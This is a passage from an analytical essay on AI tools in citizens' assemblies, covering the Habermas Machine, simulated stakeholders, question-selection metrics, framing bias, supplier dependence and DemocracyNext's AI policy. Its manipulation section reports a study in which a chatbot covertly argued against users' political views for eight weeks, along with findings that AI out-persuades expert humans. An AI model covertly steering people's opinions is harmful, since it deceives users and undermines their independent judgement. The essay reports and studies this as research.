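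But an agent that learned someone's opinions before a deliberation may represent views the person would have dropped by the end of it. In the Stanford study, opinions shifted on 66 of 72 questions within weeks. An agent trained on the participants' first answers would have had to predict those shifts, and the only way to check its predictions is to have some of the same people deliberate. Even a perfect prediction would leave the parent no better informed and no more willing to accept a decision they disagreed with. An agent seems easier to defend as a way of submitting an opinion to an assembly than as a member of one.

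### Simulated stakeholders

A more modest idea is to simulate people who are absent from the assembly. *The Empty Chair* describes a trial of this at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 delegates had volunteered and already cared about the subject, so many perspectives were missing.

For half an hour, groups of four or five drafted questions for an expert panel while the tool transcribed their conversation. GPT-4o then generated three characters for each group to represent absent stakeholders, such as a local business owner or a university maintenance worker, each with a life story and political leaning. Delegates chose one and read what that character might disagree with or find missing. The tool could also write a question on the character's behalf.

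Delegates gave the tool its highest rating for starting discussion about missing perspectives and its lowest for the questions it wrote, which some found too general. They didn't use most of those questions, though some groups did ask the panel how sustainability policies would affect small businesses. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but other discussions that day may have contributed. The study had no control group, so ordinary role-play might have worked as well. The researchers did not ask real business owners or maintenance staff whether the characters represented them fairly.

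One delegate feared that the tool could become a "poor substitute" for bringing in a wider range of people. Chwalisz and colleagues share this concern. They accept using invented characters to draft or test recommendations late in a process, but not to replace people with direct experience. They point to the Irish assembly on abortion, where testimony from people the law had affected was among the most consequential moments.

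The value of a simulated caretaker probably depends on what the group does next. It has worked as a prompt if delegates go on to invite a real caretaker, but it has replaced testimony if the organisers decide they no longer need to invite anyone. Real maintenance staff are easy to invite on a university campus. The case for simulation is stronger for people whom nobody can invite, such as residents in fifty years' time. The delegate who gave the warning suggested listing missing points without inventing a character, which is close to a use that Chwalisz and colleagues class as complementary.

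### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes group statements from the opinions of real people, who don't talk to each other. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, such as 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the software uses those rankings to run a simulated election. Members then rank a selection of the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which members rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

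Suppose the machine has three drafts for a group of five. Draft A lowers the voting age for all elections, B lowers it for local elections only, and C keeps it at 18. The invented predictions are:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | C | A |

The machine can count these rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. B beats both A and C by three to two, so it wins even though only one person put it first. This produces a compromise without anyone having to persuade anyone else. The result also depends on predictions, and C would have won if the machine had wrongly predicted that the fifth person would prefer it. Members can correct such mistakes when they rank the drafts, but only if the better draft is among those they see.

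Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at 56% of cases (50% would mean no preference), according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*. The machine was also much faster. But the human mediators were writing statements too, so the study provides little evidence about facilitators who guide a live conversation.

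Groups that used the machine became less divided, while groups that talked without a mediator did not. Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that opinions tended to move towards the majority's position. The wording of the statements does not seem to explain this shift, because the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group.

In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues concede much of what Chwalisz cares about. They acknowledge that keeping participants apart may help them speak honestly, but that trust and empathy are largely absent. They leave open whether a good proposal, or its later acceptance, requires trust and empathy. They propose scaling up in tiers. A thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would look for agreement within each group, then among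 ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. They warn that aiming for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a more basic criticism by Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. In the voting-age example, a group might learn more from arguing about why two members ranked C first than from approving B.

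### How Chwalisz's position moved

In 2025, McKinney and Chwalisz already thought that tools like the Habermas Machine stretched the meaning of "deliberation", because people do not interact directly. But they wanted to explore combining such tools with in-person deliberation, and they did not oppose experiments with scaling out. A year later, Chwalisz and colleagues wrote that one would be "hard-pressed to call it deliberation at all". They now class consensus generators that involve no human encounter as competitive, and they no longer mention combining the Habermas Machine with a meeting when they discuss it. The later paper has two additional authors, so the firmer position may not be entirely Chwalisz's.

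Their reasons don't rule out the earlier idea, in which members would spend a day talking and the machine would then draft a statement for them to criticise and rewrite. That draft would do much the same job as the first-draft summaries that Chwalisz and colleagues accept. Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar, with a human facilitator editing the machine's drafts before the group sees them. If no facilitator is available, however, Tessler and colleagues would let the machine mediate alone, whereas Chwalisz and colleagues would rather help the members learn to run the discussion themselves.

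## Bias, manipulation, dependence and the proposed safeguards

An AI tool can pass Chwalisz's test by leaving members as able to deliberate as before, and still harm an assembly. It might slant what members discuss, put off people who distrust AI, or be withdrawn by its supplier. Chwalisz and her co-authors discuss some of these risks at length and others only in passing. Several of the safeguards they want are still ideas for future work.

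### Framing

Chwalisz and colleagues describe how assemblies in Japan have used Cartographer, an app made by Plural Reality, which Shutaro Aoyama co-founded. After an expert has spoken and answered questions, each member answers the app's prompts alone, setting out what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table then reviews its members' answers on a large screen before the discussion starts. Because quieter members' views are already on the screen, confident speakers find it harder to dominate.

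Chwalisz and colleagues quote Aoyama's published warning about the app's limits. The order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can shape what people think, even if nobody intends it. Being open about how the app works helps against deliberate bias but not against this unintended influence. Aoyama calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that the app composes a coherent view and presents it to the member as if it were her own.

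If a member types that she hates waiting at the bus stop after dark, the app could summarise this as a worry about crime or as a complaint about infrequent evening buses. Her table will probably discuss whichever version appears on the screen, and she may end up defending it. A human facilitator could misread her in the same way at one table, but an app could repeat the mistake at every table.

Chwalisz and colleagues accept that a reflection tool becomes competitive if it nudges everyone towards the same positions, but they don't say how to detect this. Developers could give half the members the questions in a different order and check whether the two halves reach different views. With 40 members, this test would reveal only a large effect, so developers would need to pool results from several assemblies to detect smaller ones.

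Language models also bring biases. Sharoff explains that they amplify patterns that are frequent in their training text and can present associations as facts. Developers can tell a model to rely on a fixed set of documents, but it may override them. Even a simplification that looks faithful can change the meaning. In one of Sharoff's examples, a model simplifies a sentence about life expectancy at birth in Scotland to say that babies born from 2018 to 2020 "were expected to live" 77 or 81 years. The new version is much easier to read, but official figures of this kind usually assume that death rates stay as they are, so they don't predict how long those babies will live. The difference could mislead an assembly on pensions.

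Sharoff would also use models to turn personal stories into structured arguments, because formal settings favour people who already argue in the approved style. In a very similar use, which Chwalisz and colleagues class as competitive, software polishes a member's rough thoughts into a statement she presents as her own. Sharoff's concern is real, since practice is of little use to a member nobody listens to. A facilitator could address this concern by asking her what she wants the others to take from her story, which would keep the reasons in her own words.

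### Whose questions reach the experts

When experts can answer only a few of the participants' questions, whoever picks the questions decides which concerns get an answer. De, Gelauff and colleagues developed a way to check whether a short list of questions leaves out a large group of participants in *Question the Questions* (2025). Chwalisz and colleagues took their example of question filtering from this work.

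If *n* people submit questions and the experts can answer *k*, a group of *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve one of those answers. De and colleagues estimate how well a question serves someone by how close it is in meaning to the question that person submitted. They then look for the largest group whose members would all be better served by the same omitted question than by any question on the list. The score is the size of that group divided by *n*/*k*, and a list fails if it scores 1 or more.

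Suppose 12 people each submit a question about buses and the experts can answer three, so that four people deserve a question:

| Topic | People asking | Moderator's list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening buses | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fares | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Electric buses | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If a question about the last bus home would serve all five people in the first row better, the moderator's list scores 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 and fails. With the revised list, the largest group with a shared complaint might be two people, which gives a score of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

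De and colleagues applied the measure to 12 sessions from three online deliberations that Stanford ran, on American democratic reform and on AI chatbots and agents:

| How the list was made | Failing scores in 12 sessions |
|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions (average of 100 lists) | 12 |
| Human moderator's choice | 6 |
| Questions written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 3 |
| Best of the 100 GPT-4o lists | 0 |
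| Participants' own questions, chosen by an optimisation program | 0 |

The worst score for a moderator's list was 2.23, at a 2023 forum on chatbots. Roughly 60 of the 293 questioners there shared a complaint, and a group of 27 would have been large enough to deserve a question.

The last two rows are partly circular, because De and colleagues used the same score to pick those lists. The average GPT-4o list is a fairer comparison, and it beat the moderator's list in 10 of the 12 sessions. The optimisation program is more relevant to Chwalisz's purposes, because it matched or beat the best GPT-4o list in nine sessions without rewriting any questions. A list can therefore be made more representative without a machine rewording what participants ask, although the program may be too slow to use live with large groups.

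De and colleagues tested their measure of closeness on pairs of questions from Quora, where it was fairly good at telling duplicates from other pairs. They did not ask participants whether they felt represented. Like Dembrane's maps, the measure may treat a shared topic as a shared view. It also leaves out anyone too shy to submit a question. Still, Stanford's platform now lets moderators use it to check any list, including one they chose themselves, and see whose questions each item resembles.

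### Manipulation

Chwalisz says little about manipulation. She and her co-authors mention it as part of the hostile political climate that makes deliberation valuable, but they don't argue that AI tools manipulate assembly members.

The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from outside assemblies. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate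 the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

That reassurance may not apply to assemblies. Members come specifically to discuss the issue, so they would already be asking a chatbot about it. If the 21-point shift carried over to an assembly of fifty, about ten members would change sides. Members also hear from experts and each other, which would probably weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

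Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. Organisers who offer members a chatbot could therefore limit the length of its answers, although a chatbot as persuasive as a champion debater would still influence members strongly.

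Chwalisz and colleagues oppose chatbots that weigh arguments on members' behalf. They are more favourable to Dembrane's "Explore" function, which can ask people questions that challenge their thinking. These questions can also steer people if the software challenges only one side. An organiser could check for this by comparing the questions that supporters and opponents of the same proposal receive.

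### People who stay away

AI may also affect who agrees to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers described three tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, they asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

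Respondents' interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a modest difference of about 15% of a standard deviation, compared with an overall average of 3.95. They also expected the deliberation to be worse. The drop in interest came mainly from sceptics, while people who saw large benefits in AI, or few risks, showed little or no drop.

Even if organisers adjust the lottery so that an assembly matches the population on age and sex, it could still have too few people who distrust AI. That would be especially damaging if the assembly's subject were technology. Organisers could also ask about attitudes to AI when people register and adjust the lottery for the answers, but this can't bring in sceptics who never reply to the invitation.

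Respondents were especially wary of AI for summarising and organising arguments, tasks that Chwalisz and colleagues would let software help with. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. They were reacting to descriptions, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable. People who tried the Habermas Machine, for example, tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But most people who receive an invitation to an assembly will not have tried anything similar.

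Chwalisz and colleagues compare this distrust to the distrust that has held back the adoption of electronic voting, even though the technology exists. They warn that an unwelcome tool could undermine trust in the whole assembly.

### Dependence on suppliers

Many AI tools for assemblies run on models from a few large companies. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that if assemblies come to rely on these models, shocks to the companies would disrupt democratic practice. Prices could rise sharply, or a political dispute could cut off access to a model. They add that governments that buy in this technology lose the chance to develop the skills themselves, and that public-sector job cuts make this worse.

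Price is probably the weakest part of this argument, because processing a weekend's transcripts is likely to cost little compared with paying members and facilitators. Losing access halfway through an assembly would be more serious. The Esch assembly did not rely mainly on Dembrane for its recommendations, so it could probably have continued without the software, though sharing results between language groups would have been harder. An assembly whose facilitators no longer knew how to group ideas by hand would find it much harder to continue.

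Chwalisz and colleagues suggest using open models or models developed by public bodies, such as Spain's ALIA. They concede that these might be expensive and might not work as well at first. They also want investment in training, standards and local organisations, so that assemblies can continue when the technology fails.

DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* (2026) describes a more radical safeguard used by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and an adviser to DemocracyNext. Tang runs a model offline on a small computer in carry-on luggage. No supplier can switch it off, and the same prompt always produces the same result, so people can inspect and contest its output. This deals with dependence on suppliers but not with bias, since a model can give the same slanted answer every time. Tang and a colleague tuned it on their own writing and private messages, so it is a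 personal assistant rather than a tested tool for assemblies.

DemocracyNext itself depends on one of the big suppliers. Under its AI policy, it gives staff subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude for research, editing and analysis.

### What exists and what is planned

The firmest safeguards are in that policy, which dates from May 2026. Chwalisz is responsible for overseeing it as the institute's internal AI lead.

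| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| A team member reviews, verifies and takes responsibility for every AI output | Adopted by DemocracyNext |
| Staff ask permission before recording external meetings | Adopted by DemocracyNext |
| Staff never upload assembly participants' personal data to AI tools | Adopted by DemocracyNext |
| Guidance for members on how and why their assembly uses AI | Proposed in the 2026 paper as future work |
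| Clear provenance for training data and model behaviour | Called for in the 2026 paper |
| Shared principles and protocols for using new technology | Planned by the DelibTech Network |

The adopted rules bind only DemocracyNext's staff and the contractors and associates it hires, so a city that runs its own assembly need not follow them. The policy requires a review at least once a year, but DemocracyNext promises on its website to do one at least every quarter.

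Human reviewers can easily miss omissions, such as one group's concerns being left out of a list of 11 questions. To catch these, they need a check on the whole list, such as the one De and colleagues developed.

Disclosure to members is less developed. The policy commits staff to being open about AI with each other and, where relevant, with partners and funders, but it doesn't specifically require them to explain their tools to assembly members, beyond asking permission to record. Chwalisz and colleagues want guidance that lets members make an informed judgement about AI instead of passively accepting it. That guidance would have to tell members what happens if they say no. If one person at a table of six objects to the recording, the organisers need to know whether to switch it off or move that person.

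Provenance means knowing where a model's training data came from and why the model behaves as it does. Chwalisz and colleagues say that an assembly is only as trustworthy as the provenance of the models it uses. An organiser can ask a supplier for this information but can't easily make a large company provide it, which is another reason Chwalisz and colleagues are interested in public models.

DemocracyNext lists developing "principles and protocols" among the aims of the DelibTech Network, but its page for the network lists no published ones. DemocracyNext's invitation to new members, *The Deliberation & Technology (DelibTech) Network*, proposes a meeting within the following 12 months on reducing risks. The network's members include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and someone from the Anthropic Institute. These members could help get problems fixed, but they would also be helping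 to write principles about dependence on their own employers.

### Recordings and the ban on personal data

The policy's ban on uploading participants' personal data is hard to reconcile with recording assemblies. The policy also approves Dembrane for supporting workshops and generating summaries, and in Esch that tool recorded and transcribed members' conversations. Under European law, personal data includes any information about an identifiable person, so a recording of someone's voice will often qualify.

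Leaving speakers' names out of the transcript reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a group of 40, a remark about running the bakery by the station could identify someone. Members also talk about their health and families, partly because good facilitation encourages them to.

Esch did not necessarily break the rule. Another firm ran the sessions, and the assembly began two months before the date on the policy. DemocracyNext may also have meant the ban for things like membership lists, since the examples of personal data elsewhere in the policy are names, email addresses and phone numbers. But the policy uses the word "never" and makes no exception for recordings that members have agreed to. DemocracyNext could add an exception that specifies the approved tool, who can hear the recordings and when they will be deleted. It already tells staff to explain the deletion of recorded Zoom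 sessions.

### The objection to technological fixes

Some scholars of deliberative democracy think this discussion is too narrow. They argue that treating an assembly's problems as technical ones, such as translation or the number of participants, diverts attention from who owns the technology and whether small assemblies are the right goal. They count McKinney and Chwalisz's 2025 paper on scaling as an example. In their view, an assembly takes people out of the parties, unions and movements through which they could exert power, and consults them as individuals. They would rather strengthen those organisations and make room for open political conflict.

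The question of ownership is practical because technology companies are closely involved in research on deliberation. De works at Meta, and a third of the sessions in the study of expert questions came from Meta-sponsored forums about the kind of product the company makes. These ties don't make the results wrong.

Chwalisz's work partly answers the ownership question. The 2026 paper criticises reliance on large AI companies, supports public alternatives and acknowledges that pressure to win contracts and cut costs influences which tools organisers use. But it sets aside questions about computing power and supply chains, and leaves the economics of AI in assemblies mostly to future research. It doesn't say who would pay for a public model or how citizens would control it.

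The paper says less about whether assemblies are the right goal. It says its ideas also apply in cooperatives and membership associations, so assemblies could work inside organisations that have power of their own. Sortition can also reach people who would never join a party or a union. But a union can call a strike if an employer ignores it, while a citizens' assembly usually breaks up after making its recommendations. To address this, McKinney and Chwalisz proposed in 2025 that assemblies be made permanent and given more influence over decisions. That depends on politicians agreeing to share power, and better software would do little to persuade them.
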